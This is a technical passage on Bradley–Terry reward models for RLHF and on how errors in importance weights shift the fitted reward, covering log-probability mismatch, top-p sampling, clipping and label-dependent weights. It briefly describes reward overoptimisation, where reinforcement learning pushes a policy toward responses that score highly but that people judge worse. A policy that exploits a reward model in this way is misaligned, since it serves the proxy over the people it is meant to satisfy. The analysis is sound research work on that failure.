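# When importance-weight errors matter for fitted Bradley–Terry reward models

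## Bradley–Terry reward models, importance weights and the errors in them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The reward model itself is usually trained on comparisons rather than scores. An annotator, who may be a person or another model, picks the better of two responses to a prompt. The prompt, the two responses and the label that records the choice form a preference pair.

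The responses in those pairs come from one language model, but developers then use the fitted reward model to score responses from a different one. A standard correction gives each pair an importance weight, so that the reward model is fitted for the responses it will later score. Computing the right weights requires probabilities that are hard to obtain exactly, so the weights used are often wrong, sometimes by large factors. Some of these errors change the fitted reward substantially, while others have no effect on it.

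### The Bradley–Terry likelihood

Getting from comparisons to rewards requires an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one goes back to 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for ranking items from paired comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from a positive strength p for each item, with item i beating item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, and dividing numerator and denominator by the first exponential, gives the form that reward models use:

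P(a beats b, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a probability. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability 0.73, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred with probability 0.95.

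In a reward model the function r is a network with parameters θ, typically a language model with a small linear layer on top that outputs one number. Developers choose θ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameters that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Taking logarithms, changing the sign and averaging over n pairs turns this into a loss to minimise:

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r_θ(x, chosen) − r_θ(x, rejected)).

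The difference inside σ is the margin of the pair. A margin of 1 contributes 0.31 to the sum, and a margin of −1, where the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, contributes 1.31. As the margin grows, the contribution shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

If the reward is linear, r_θ(x, a) = θ · φ(x, a) for a fixed feature vector φ, then the margin is the dot product of θ and the difference between the two feature vectors. This loss is then exactly that of logistic regression without an intercept, with feature differences as inputs and labels as outputs. A neural network also learns the features, so the problem is no longer convex, but the likelihood is the same and the last layer still performs logistic regression on feature differences. This equivalence is useful because statisticians have long studied how logistic regression behaves with unequal weights, a wrong model and linearly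 separable data.

The data determine rewards only up to a constant. As Lambert notes, adding the same number to every score leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. The constant can also differ between prompts, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. For any function c, r(x, a) + c(x) therefore fits the data as well as r(x, a), so a reward of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another don't show which response is better. An error in the weights matters only if it changes the differences in fitted reward between responses to the same prompt.

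### From one policy's responses to another's

In the RLHF literature, a language model is called a policy because it defines a probability for every possible response to a prompt. The preference pairs normally come from an early policy trained to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, and the reward model has to score kinds of responses that were rare or absent in its training data. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) treat this as the cause of overoptimisation, a known failure in which the reward keeps rising while the quality of the responses, as people judge it, stagnates or falls.

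Collecting fresh comparisons for each new policy would solve the problem, at a price in money and time. The alternative is to reuse the old pairs and count some of them more than others. Call the distribution that the training pairs came from the source distribution, and the one on which the reward model should be accurate the target distribution. In the source distribution, the probability of a prompt x, responses a and b and a particular label is the product

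P(x) · π_old(a) · π_old(b) · P(label, given x, a and b),

where π_old(a) stands for the probability that the old policy gives to response a on prompt x. In the target distribution the two middle factors change to π_new(a) and π_new(b), while the outer factors stay as they were. The prompts are the same. The label probability is the same too, because an annotator who reads the same two texts has the same chance of preferring the first, whichever policy generated them. Dividing the target probability by the source probability, the prompt and label factors cancel:

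w(x, a, b) = π_new(a) π_new(b) / (π_old(a) π_old(b)).

This ratio, w, is the pair's importance weight. Multiplying each pair's loss by w makes the expected loss on source data equal to the expected unweighted loss on target data. If both responses in a pair are three times as probable under the new policy as under the old one, the pair has a weight of nine.

The cancellation assumes covariate shift, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines as a change in the distribution of the inputs while the distribution of the label given the input stays fixed. If the new policy will also receive different prompts, the weight must also be multiplied by the ratio of prompt probabilities. If different annotators would judge the new responses, the label factor no longer cancels, and the weight cannot be computed from policy probabilities alone.

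The formula treats a and b alike and does not depend on which one won, so swapping the label without changing the texts leaves a correct weight unchanged. A label-dependent weight, which changes under this swap, cannot be correct in this setting.

Importance weighting also requires coverage, because no weight can recover a response that the old policy could never have generated. Ackermann and colleagues observe that language models meet this condition automatically, since their output layer gives every possible response a positive probability. This is true of the model's own distribution, but not of many common ways of sampling from it. Top-p sampling, for example, discards all but the most probable continuations at each step, so some responses can never appear in the data, whatever probability the output layer gives them.

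Even if annotators' preferences stay the same, importance weights can matter when the reward model is too simple to represent those preferences. Suppose a reward model with one parameter, r = θ × length, is fitted to comparisons of summaries, and annotators prefer longer summaries up to 60 words and shorter ones beyond that. The best θ is positive for an old policy that generates summaries of 20 to 50 words and negative for a new policy that generates 70 to 100 words. No value of θ suits both, so the weights determine which policy's summaries the model fits. A more flexible model that can represent a reward that rises and then falls could match the annotators on both short and long summaries. With unlimited data, it would find the same reward under either set of weights.

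A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true preference probability for every pair, and misspecified otherwise. The best-fitting parameter is the one that minimises the expected weighted loss with unlimited data. For a misspecified model, it generally depends on the weights, as in the example of the summaries. Ackermann and colleagues base their case for weighting on misspecification. They assume that the true human reward generally lies outside the set of functions the network can represent. A later section covers how far this is true of large networks.

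### What a weight error can look like

Let w be the correct weight of a pair and w(1 + ε) the weight the fit uses. The relative difference ε is the weight error. When ε = 1 the weight is twice what it should be, and when ε = −1 the pair drops out of the data. Weights are products of many probabilities, so their errors can span orders of magnitude, and the error in log w, which equals log(1 + ε), is often easier to use. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An error of 0.1 nats is about 10 per cent, 1 nat is a factor of 2.7 and 4 nats is a factor of 55.

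How ε varies across pairs matters more than its size. If ε is the same for every pair, it scales all the weights, and therefore the loss, by the same factor, which doesn't move the minimum. The factor can affect the fit only through the optimiser's settings, because a loss ten times as large has gradients ten times as large and counts ten times as much relative to a fixed penalty on the parameters. Dividing the weights by their average removes this effect.

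In a second pattern, the errors are noise unrelated to the prompt, the responses or the label. Some pairs get too much weight and others too little, but averaged over the noise, every pair has the right weight times a common factor. The best-fitting parameter therefore doesn't change, though estimates of it from finite data are less precise.

Errors that vary with the content of the pair have a different effect. For example, if long responses systematically get too much weight, the model is fitted to a population with more long responses than the new policy generates. In general, w(1 + ε) is the correct weight for a different target distribution, the intended one multiplied by 1 + ε. Whether the error has a noticeable effect depends on how well a single reward function can fit both distributions.

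Finally, the error may depend on the label. Doubling a pair's weight only when response a beats response b gives the pair more influence on the fit and also makes a appear more popular than it is. The reward model learns this distorted preference even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network.

### Errors from summing log-probabilities

A language model generates a response as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the probability of the response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In practice, software works with logarithms. To compute log w, it takes each token's log-probability under the new policy minus its log-probability under the old one, then sums these differences over all the tokens of both responses, so small errors in the differences can add up.

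Suppose a pair's two responses have 200 tokens in total, and the term for each token is off by 0.02 nats, or about 2 per cent. If the errors are independent and average zero, most of them cancel. Their sum is typically about 0.02 × √200, or 0.28 nats, which makes the weight too large or too small by a factor of about 1.33. If the errors all have the same sign, they add up to 0.02 × 200 = 4 nats, and the weight is off by a factor of about 55.

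The factor of 55 would be harmless if every pair had 200 tokens, because it would scale all the weights equally. Real pairs differ in length, so a systematic error that is constant per token produces weight errors that vary with content. With the same error per token, the log weight is off by 2 nats for a pair of 100 tokens and by 6 nats for a pair of 300, so the longer pair gets 55 times too much weight relative to the shorter one. Independent errors also bias the weights slightly, by an amount that depends on length, because taking exponentials of symmetric noise raises its mean. If the errors are roughly normal, the average weight of a 200-token pair is about 4 per cent too high.

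The best measurements of whether errors of 0.02 nats are realistic, and whether they cancel, come from reinforcement learning on language models. Training systems in that field generate responses with one piece of software, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, and the two compute slightly different token probabilities even with identical parameters. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, compared the two token by token on a response that the model Qwen3-8B gave to a competition mathematics problem. They found clear gaps in the log-probabilities, and at some positions even the most probable token differed. These are not reward-model data, but anyone who samples preference pairs with an inference engine and later recomputes the probabilities in training code makes the same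 comparison.

The size of the gap depends on the number format. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured about 0.02 nats per token when the sampler used FP8, an eight-bit format that saves memory, and less than 0.001 with the sixteen-bit format BF16. On long responses, the FP8 gap summed to 8.9 nats. Responses in those runs had at most 377 tokens. Over 377 tokens, independent errors of 0.02 would sum to about 0.4 nats and errors of a single sign to about 7.5, so the measured errors seem to have mostly had the same sign, unless a few tokens had errors far above the average.

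There is a reason to expect some accumulation. When one distribution generates the tokens and a slightly different one scores them, the average log-ratio of the scoring probability to the generating probability is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are and is never negative. Recomputed probabilities for the old policy's own responses are therefore too low on average. They are in the denominator of the weight, so this error raises the weight, and raises it more for longer responses. The effect is tiny when the discrepancy is tiny, because the divergence shrinks with the square of the discrepancy.

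BF16 does not always make the problem negligible either. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) allowed a small reasoning model up to 32,000 tokens per question and compared the probabilities of whole responses across the two engines. With BF16, the mismatch grew with the length of the response. The mismatch was about 24 times smaller with FP16, which uses more of its sixteen bits for precision and fewer for range. BF16 rounding is probably a minor concern for summaries of a hundred words, but a larger one for pairs of long chains of reasoning.

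Rounding also affects some text more than other text. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) expressed the disagreement between engines as a shift d in the log-odds of the sampled token. If the training engine gives the token probability p, the ratio of the two engines' probabilities is exactly p + (1 − p)e^d. The spread of d was nearly the same for confident and unconfident tokens, but a given d changes the ratio more when p is small. With d = 0.5, the ratio is 1.58 for a token of probability 0.1 and 1.006 for a token of probability 0.99. Errors in the weight are therefore concentrated in passages where the model was uncertain about the next token, so they again depend on content.

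The same measurements show that the square-root calculation above is not reliable for every model. In an ordinary dense model, the shifts clustered tightly around zero. But Yu and colleagues found a heavy tail of large shifts in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. They traced much of this tail to the two engines choosing different subnetworks. One or two tokens can then account for most of the error in a whole response, and averaging over 200 tokens does little to reduce it.

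Bookkeeping can cause larger errors than arithmetic. Li and colleagues list several ways in which recorded probabilities fail to describe the distribution that produced the tokens. Converting a response to text and back can produce a different token sequence with a different probability, which is a risk for any preference data set that stores only text. Sampling from an outdated copy of the policy also causes errors. In their experiments, the sampler kept its initial parameters while the trainer kept updating, and the gap between them grew by about 0.7 nats per response with each training step.

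Top-p sampling is the easiest to quantify. With p = 0.95, the sampler keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95 and rescales them to sum to one. This raises the log-probability of each sampled token above the model's own value by between 0 and −log 0.95, or 0.051 nats. Computing the importance weight from the model's unmodified probabilities therefore produces errors in the log weight that all have the same sign and can add up to 10 nats over 200 tokens. The error per token is near zero where the model was almost certain and close to the maximum where many continuations were plausible. For their comparison of engines, Qi and colleagues switched top-p sampling off and set the sampling temperature to 1 so that the two sets of probabilities would be directly comparable. Preference data gathered for other purposes may have been sampled without these settings.

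### Unknown source policies and estimated ratios

All of this requires access to the old policy's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which needs that policy's probability for every response in the reward model's training data. Pairs do not meet this requirement if a developer assembled them from several models, or from a model whose interface returns only text.

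Importance weights can still be computed for pairs from a mixture of policies if the mixture's components are known. When policy k supplied a share c_k of the pairs, and both responses in a pair came from the same policy, the denominator of the weight should be the sum over k of c_k π_k(a) π_k(b). Using a single policy instead of the mixture gives far too much weight to pairs that this policy would rarely generate but another contributor generated often. The error depends on the style of the contributing models, so it varies with content.

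A more drastic shortcut is to leave out the denominator. Weighted Preference Optimization (Zhou et al., 2024) multiplies the loss of each preference pair by a weight built from the current policy's probabilities alone. It trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, but its weight can also be wrong. Ackermann et al. show that it is a correct importance weight only if the source policy was uniform over responses. For any other source policy, the factor 1 + ε is proportional to π_old(a)π_old(b). Responses typical of the old policy get too much weight, and long responses, whose probability is a product of more factors, get far too little unless the method rescales for length.

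Where no policy probabilities are available, one can estimate the ratio from samples, commonly by training a classifier to tell target pairs from source pairs. If it gives a pair the probability c of being a target pair, the estimated weight is c / (1 − c), times the number of source pairs over the number of target pairs in its training set. Omitting that last factor scales every weight equally and does no harm. Errors in c are more troublesome. Kimura and Hino warn that density-ratio estimates deteriorate markedly when the two distributions are far apart, which is also when weights are most needed for a reward model. A classifier of limited capacity may pick up length and formatting, which are easy to detect, but miss subtler differences between the policies, and its errors will then vary with the differences it missed.

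The weights from a classifier can also depend on the label. If its input is an ordered triple of prompt, chosen response and rejected response, it may return a different value when the two responses are swapped, although the true ratio is symmetric. If the labels on the target pairs come from an existing reward model instead of annotators, the classifier can learn the difference between the two sets of labels along with the difference between the policies. Filtering out every pair whose label contradicts an existing reward model makes the weight depend on the label too, because the same texts get a weight of 0 with one label and 1 with the other. Averaging a classifier's log-ratio over both orders of the responses removes its dependence on the label, provided that its input does not include the labels in any other way.

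### Errors that practitioners introduce on purpose

Exact weights are often too unstable to use. Kimura and Hino describe plain importance weighting as unbiased and well behaved in large samples but numerically unstable in small ones, where a few pairs with very large weights can dominate the fit. The usual remedies change the weights to reduce variance, which introduces some bias.

Flattening raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. Setting η = 1 keeps the exact weight, and η = 0 weights every pair equally. Clipping replaces any weight above a threshold C with C, and a stricter variant, masking, sets such weights to zero. Qi and colleagues give both formulas for reinforcement learning, and the same formulas apply to pairs. Relative weights divide the target probability by a mixture of the source and target probabilities in proportions α and 1 − α. In terms of w, the relative weight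 is w / (α + (1 − α)w), which never exceeds 1 / (1 − α). Kimura and Hino attach their mixing parameter λ to the target distribution, so their λ is 1 − α here. The table gives each rule, the factor by which it changes the correct weight, and its effect on one very large and one very small weight.

| Rule | Weight used | Factor 1 + ε | Result for w = 100 | Result for w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
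| Exact | w | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Flattening, η = 0.5 | w^η | w^(η − 1) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Clipping, C = 10 | min(w, C) | min(1, C/w) | 10 | 0.01 |
| Masking, C = 10 | w if w ≤ C, otherwise 0 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Relative, α = 0.9 | w / (α + (1 − α)w) | 1 / (α + (1 − α)w) | 9.2 | 0.011 |

Each of these errors is a function of w alone, so it can vary with content but cannot depend on the label unless w already did. The errors predictably make pairs typical of the new policy count for less, relative to the rest, than they should. In effect, the model is fitted to a population somewhere between the old policy's responses and the new policy's. The rules can also be combined, as when Ackermann and colleagues flatten relative weights in their experiments with language models.

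A cap meant to control the variance of a reward-model fit has to apply to the product of the token ratios, because a pair weight multiplies the ratios of all the tokens in two responses. Even if each of 200 ratios is limited to 2, their product can still reach 2^200. Much of the clipping in reinforcement learning applies to each token's ratio separately, and Yu and colleagues refine this with a cap that tightens as the model's confidence in the token rises.

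### When an error can reach the reward

The same weight error can be harmless in one fit and serious in another, depending on whether the reward model is misspecified, how much data there is, and whether training separates the data, meaning that the network gives every training pair a positive margin. If the model is well-specified, any positive weights that ignore the label lead to the true preference probabilities once there is enough data, so an error that varies with length does no more lasting damage than a common scale factor. With few pairs, uneven weights make the fitted reward less precise, even when the model is well-specified and the weights are exactly right. A network that can separate the data can keep lowering the loss on every pair at once, whatever the weights, and the longer it trains, the less the weights may affect the final reward.

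## How a weight error moves the fitted reward

With unlimited data and an optimum at finite parameters, there is no sampling noise, so any change in the fitted reward comes from the weights. We can then calculate the effect of a weight error exactly if the model is well-specified, and with a simple approximation if it is not.

### Wrong weights in a well-specified model

Write z for a prompt and its two responses, (x, a, b). Let p(z) be the true probability that a wins, d_θ(z) = r_θ(x, a) − r_θ(x, b) the reward difference, and q_θ(z) = σ(d_θ(z)) the model's probability that a wins. The label y is 1 if a wins and 0 if b wins, so the loss of one comparison is −y log q_θ − (1 − y) log(1 − q_θ). Its gradient with respect to the parameters is

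−(y − q_θ(z)) ∇d_θ(z).

Averaging over the labels that annotators would give to z replaces y with p(z):

expected gradient for z = −(p(z) − q_θ(z)) ∇d_θ(z).

Suppose the model is well-specified, so that some parameter setting θ* gives the true probabilities. At θ* the bracket is zero for every z. The expected gradient is therefore zero for each pair separately, and multiplying it by a weight v(z) leaves it at zero.

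θ* minimizes the weighted expected loss, which a zero gradient alone would not guarantee. For each z, the expected loss exceeds its lowest possible value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted preference probabilities. This divergence is never negative and is zero at θ*, so a sum of these divergences with positive weights is smallest there. The argument does not require a convex loss, so it applies to neural networks as well as linear rewards. In *Lecture 3*, Tian (2024) gives it for maximum likelihood in general and credits the original analysis to Shimodaira.

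Giving a pair a weight of 1,000 has the same effect on the expected loss as collecting 1,000 times as many comparisons of it. If annotators prefer response a 70 per cent of the time, they still do so in the larger sample, so the model's best prediction for the pair is still 0.7.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, went further than invariance and showed that, under correct specification, uniform weights are the best choice in large samples because they give ordinary maximum likelihood, the most accurate option. Other weights are less accurate because they increase variance, which belongs with the discussion of finite data. Kato and Kawarazaki (2019), in *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data*, use invariance to define correct specification. They call a regression model correctly specified if its error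 has a mean of zero at every input, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

### Conditions for the invariance

The weights must be positive on enough of the data. A weight of zero removes a pair from the likelihood, which then places no direct constraint on that pair's reward difference. Kato and Kawarazaki rule this out by assuming a density ratio strictly between zero and infinity at every input, but the masking rule from the previous section violates that assumption. A model with few parameters may still recover the right rewards for the masked pairs by extrapolating from the rest. A flexible network may have many parameter settings that agree on the remaining pairs but differ on the masked ones.

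The data must also identify the reward. Suppose annotators have compared response A with B and C with D, but neither A nor B with C or D. If each response has its own free reward, the data determine the reward gap within each pair but not between the pairs, and no choice of weights can change that. A network that shares parameters across responses will still produce a gap between the pairs, but its size depends on the architecture and the optimiser. Positive weights don't change which parameter settings minimise the expected loss, but if there are several, the weights can influence which one training reaches. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, avoid this problem by assuming a unique minimiser.

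Finally, the average weight must not depend on the label, given the prompt and responses. A noisy weight that is 3 on one run and 0.5 on the next does no harm in the limit, as long as its average for a given z is the same whether a or b wins.

### Weights that depend on the label

Let v₁(z) be the weight of a pair when a wins and v₀(z) its weight when b wins. The expected weighted loss for z is

−p v₁ log q − (1 − p) v₀ log(1 − q),

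and setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q = p v₁ / (p v₁ + (1 − p) v₀).

In terms of the logit, log(q / (1 − q)), which in a Bradley–Terry model is the reward difference, this becomes

logit q = logit p + log(v₁/v₀).

If A beats B with true probability 0.7 and the comparisons A wins get double weight, the fitted probability is 1.4 / (1.4 + 0.3) = 0.82. The fitted reward difference rises from 0.85 to 1.54, an increase of log 2.

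How much of this bias enters the reward depends on what distinguishes A from B. If A is the response that the annotator saw first, and the software chose the order at random, each response is A half the time. A win then has an average weight of 1.5 for either response, and the bias disappears. If A always comes from the newer of two policies, the bias remains, and the reward model will add as much as 0.69 to the reward for the features that distinguish the two policies.

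A more damaging version can arise from a small programming mistake. The correct weight multiplies the policy ratio of both responses. Suppose the code uses the ratio of the chosen response only, so that the weight is g(a) when a wins and g(b) when b wins, with g = π_new/π_old. The extra term in the logit is then log g(a) − log g(b), which is itself a difference between two scores. A flexible enough reward model can absorb it completely, and the fitted reward becomes

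r(x, a) + log(π_new(a) / π_old(a)).

The reward model now gives the new policy extra reward for generating text that the policy already favours. This extra reward can be large. A log-ratio of 5 nats, which is ordinary for a long response, adds 5 to the reward, and a reward difference of only 3 already corresponds to a 95 per cent preference.

Confidence weighting has a similar effect. A developer who distrusts noisy labels might multiply each pair's loss by the probability that an existing reward model gives to the recorded label. The ratio v₁/v₀ is then the existing model's odds that a wins, so the fitted reward difference is the true one plus the existing model's. If annotators prefer a with probability 0.7 and the existing model also gives 0.7, the new model gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84. In the extreme case, where the developer discards every pair whose label contradicts the existing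 model, the fitted probability goes to 1 and the reward difference has no finite optimum. Both practices may still be worthwhile if many labels are mistakes, but neither estimates the annotators' preferences.

Econometricians have known the distinction for decades from survey sampling. Keeping an observation with probability v has the same effect on the expected loss, up to scale, as keeping every observation and weighting it by v. *Efficient estimation and stratified sampling* (Imbens and Lancaster, 1996) describes variable probability sampling, in which researchers draw observations at random and then keep each with a probability that depends on its stratum. If the strata depend only on explanatory variables, the sampling is exogenous. *Missing Data* (Imbens and Wooldridge, 2007) links the conditions under which missing data can be ignored without bias to exogenous sampling. *Asymptotic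 Properties of Weighted M-Estimators for Variable Probability Samples* (Wooldridge, 1999) covers a general class of weighted estimators that includes maximum likelihood. It finds that when the strata depend on exogenous variables, the unweighted estimator is more efficient than the weighted one under a further condition on the variance. For preference data, the explanatory variables are the prompt and the two responses, and the outcome is the label.

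In *On the weighted maximum likelihood estimator for endogenous stratified samples*, Ramalho and Ramalho call a sample endogenously stratified if the chance of selection depends on the outcome. The remedy is to use weights that also depend on the outcome. Suppose a data set keeps every pair in which A won and half of those in which B won. An unweighted fit gives 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.15), which is again 0.82, and doubling the weight of the remaining B wins brings it back to 0.7. Ramalho and Ramalho point out that the usual weighted estimator needs the population share of each stratum. A developer who downloads a filtered preference data set rarely has the equivalent. The policy ratio cannot replace these shares, because it corrects for how the responses were chosen and not for how the labels were selected.

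### The first-order shift in a misspecified model

A misspecified model has no parameter setting that makes every expected gradient zero. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), Halbert White showed that the maximum likelihood estimate still converges, to the parameter with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. That divergence is an average over inputs, so under covariate shift the best-fitting parameter depends on which input distribution is used. Shimodaira showed that when the model is misspecified, the weight that asymptotically minimizes expected Kullback–Leibler loss on the target is the ratio of the target density to the source density.

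Let θ₀ be the best-fitting parameter under the correct weights w. Write m(z) = p(z) − q_θ₀(z) for the misfit of a pair, which is positive when the model underrates response a. At θ₀ the average gradient is zero:

E[w · m · ∇d] = 0.

The misfits on individual pairs balance out, though they are not zero. If the model underrates a feature on some pairs, it overrates it on others, and the weights determine how much each group counts.

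Replacing w with w(1 + ε) upsets the balance. At θ₀ the left-hand side is now E[w · ε · m · ∇d], and the parameters have to move until the average gradient is zero again. A small move δθ changes the left-hand side by about −H δθ, where H is the Hessian of the weighted loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. Setting the sum of the two to zero gives

δθ ≈ H⁻¹ E[w · ε · m · ∇d].

For a linear reward, H is the average of w · q(1 − q) · ∇d ∇dᵀ. For a neural network, H has an additional term from the curvature of the reward. The formula requires H to be invertible, so for a network with redundant parameters it applies only to the parameter directions that the data determine.

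The factor w makes the expectation equal to the target average of ε · m · ∇d. A very large relative error on pairs that the new policy almost never generates therefore has little effect, provided the inflated weight remains small. The order of the two responses doesn't affect the result, because swapping them reverses the sign of both the misfit and the gradient and leaves their product unchanged.

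The two harmless patterns from the previous section drop out of the formula. If ε is the same for all pairs, it factors out of the expectation and multiplies E[w · m · ∇d], which is zero. Subtracting the average error from ε therefore doesn't change the result, so the expectation is the covariance, over target pairs, between the weight error and m · ∇d.

If the noise averages zero for every pair and either label, the expectation is also zero. In this case the cancellation is exact for noise of any size, as long as the average weight is finite.

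The remaining errors matter to the extent that they correlate with the model's misfit. For example, a length-dependent error is harmless if the model makes similar mistakes on long and short pairs, but it moves the fit if the model systematically overrates detailed answers when both responses are long. Kato and Kawarazaki note that the weighted and unweighted fits can coincide even though the model is misspecified. This happens when the difference between the two sets of weights has zero covariance with the misfit.

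### A worked example with two types of pair

Suppose a reward model has one parameter, a bonus θ for responses that contain a bulleted list. In every pair, exactly one response has a list. Half of the prompts ask for instructions, and annotators prefer the response with the list with probability 0.8. The other half are casual questions, and that probability is 0.5. All the correct weights are 1.

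The model must give both types of prompt the same probability. The misfits balance when that probability is the average, 0.65, which corresponds to a logit of 0.619. The misfit is then +0.15 on instruction prompts and −0.15 on casual ones.

If instruction prompts get 10 per cent too much weight, the exact fit is (1.1 × 0.8 + 0.5) / 2.1 = 0.657, and the logit rises by 0.032. The formula gives a shift of 0.033, because the expectation is ½ × 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.0075 and H is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The table covers larger errors. Its last column applies the formula after dividing the weights by their average, which makes the weight errors smaller without changing the fit.

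| Weight on instruction prompts | Fitted probability | Fitted logit | Exact shift in logit | Formula | Formula, weights divided by their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.650 | 0.619 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.657 | 0.651 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.847 | 0.228 | 0.330 | 0.220 |
| 55 | 0.795 | 1.353 | 0.734 | 17.8 | 0.636 |

A systematic error of 0.02 nats per token over 200 tokens produces the factor of 55. This factor moves the fitted probability from 0.65 to 0.795, close to the 0.8 it would reach if the casual prompts were removed. The one-parameter model's fitted probability always lies between the two true probabilities, so even a large weight error does limited harm when those probabilities are close together.

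If the reward model has a separate bonus for each type of prompt, weight errors don't change the fitted reward. The fitted bonus is 1.386 on instruction prompts and 0 on casual ones in every row of the table, because each parameter has only one probability to match.

A modest shift can still reverse a ranking. Suppose annotators instead disliked lists in casual answers, preferring them with probability only 0.3. The correct shared fit would be 0.55, a small bonus for lists. If the weight on instruction prompts fell below two-thirds of its correct value, the fitted probability would drop below 0.5 and the bonus would become a penalty. Reinforcement learning on that reward would remove lists everywhere, including from answers to instruction prompts, where annotators want them.

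### How large the shift can be

For a linear reward, if q(1 − q) is roughly the same for all pairs, the formula also implies that the root-mean-square change in predicted probability over target pairs is at most about the root-mean-square value of ε · m, with ε measured from its average. The worked example reaches this limit because its weight error lines up perfectly with the misfit. Its weights, 1.1 and 1, are each about 4.8 per cent from their average, and 0.048 × 0.15 is about 0.007, the change from 0.650 to 0.657. If a reward model's probabilities are typically off by 0.03, weight errors of 20 per cent would change its predictions by at most about 0.006 on average.

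That limit applies only to the target distribution. Suppose almost every response with a bulleted list also has headings. The data then determine the sum of the reward bonuses for lists and headings well but leave the split between them uncertain. A weight error can therefore shift much of the reward from lists to headings with little effect on typical pairs, but the reward for a response with headings and no list would change by the full amount. Reinforcement learning searches for unusual responses with high rewards, so it may find such cases even if a held-out set of target pairs contains hardly any.

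The formula can be applied to the errors that practitioners actually make. Take the reward from the previous section that is proportional to length, r = θ × length, with annotators who prefer longer summaries only up to 60 words. Suppose the log weight is too high by a small amount c for every word in the pair. To first order ε = c(|a| + |b|), where |a| is the length of a, and the gradient of the reward difference is |a| − |b|. Their product is c(|a|² − |b|²), so

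δθ ≈ c H⁻¹ E[w · m · (|a|² − |b|²)].

The shift is proportional to the covariance between the misfit and the difference in squared length, the quadratic term that the linear reward omits. Because annotators start to dislike added length when summaries are long, the expectation is typically negative, and overweighting long pairs lowers θ.

Flattening works in the same way. With η just below 1, the error is about −(1 − η) log w, so the shift in the fit depends on how the misfit varies with log w, that is, with how typical a pair is of the new policy. Flattening adds little bias if the reward model is about equally wrong, in the same directions, on pairs that both policies favour and on pairs that only the new policy favours.

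### Estimated ratios and a partial remedy

Estimating the density ratio makes the same problem worse, because the error in the estimate shrinks slowly. Kato and colleagues consider parametric regression, including logistic models, with a bounded density ratio estimated from n source inputs and m target inputs. For a common kernel-based estimator, the error in the ratio shrinks like min(n, m) to the power −1/(2(1 + γ)), where γ is between 0 and 1 and depends on how complicated the ratio is, so the exponent is between −1/2 and −1/4. With 10,000 inputs on each side, and ignoring constants, the error could be around 0.1 when the ordinary sampling error is 0.01. In a misspecified model, this slowly shrinking error carries over to the fitted parameters.

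Their remedy uses a second, more flexible estimate of the outcome. It predicts outcomes for unlabelled target inputs, fits the parametric model to these predictions, and uses the weighted source data only to correct the predictions' errors. They work with squared loss, but the construction carries over to preference pairs. Let p̂(z) be a separate estimate of the probability that a wins, perhaps from a model that reads both responses together. The expected shift then becomes

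δθ ≈ H⁻¹ E[w · ε · (p − p̂) · ∇d],

with the error of p̂ in place of the reward model's misfit. If p̂ is accurate, a poor weight does little harm, and if the weight is accurate, a poor p̂ does little harm. This is double robustness, which Wooldridge (2004), in *Inverse probability weighted estimation for general missing data problems*, discusses for estimates of average treatment effects and credits to Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins. Kato and colleagues also split the data, so that each half supplies the estimates for the other. The unlabelled target pairs are easy to get for a reward model, since a developer can sample them from the new policy. A good p̂ is harder to come by, because it must be accurate on responses that the labelled data cover thinly.

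### Kernel ridge regression and flexible models

The worked example has one parameter. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) examined mathematically whether the problem fades in models with very many parameters. Earlier theory had covered misspecified parametric models and well-specified nonparametric models. They studied misspecified nonparametric models and allowed the weights to be wrong.

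Their setting is kernel ridge regression, which predicts a number y from an input x by choosing the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σ v(xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖².

The function f comes from a space defined by a kernel, which measures similarity between inputs. The penalty λ‖f‖² discourages complicated functions. A linear kernel gives linear regression, a Gaussian or Matérn kernel gives a nonparametric model, and a neural tangent kernel approximates a wide neural network. The outputs are bounded, and the weight v can be any density ratio between some distribution and the source, subject to conditions on its moments.

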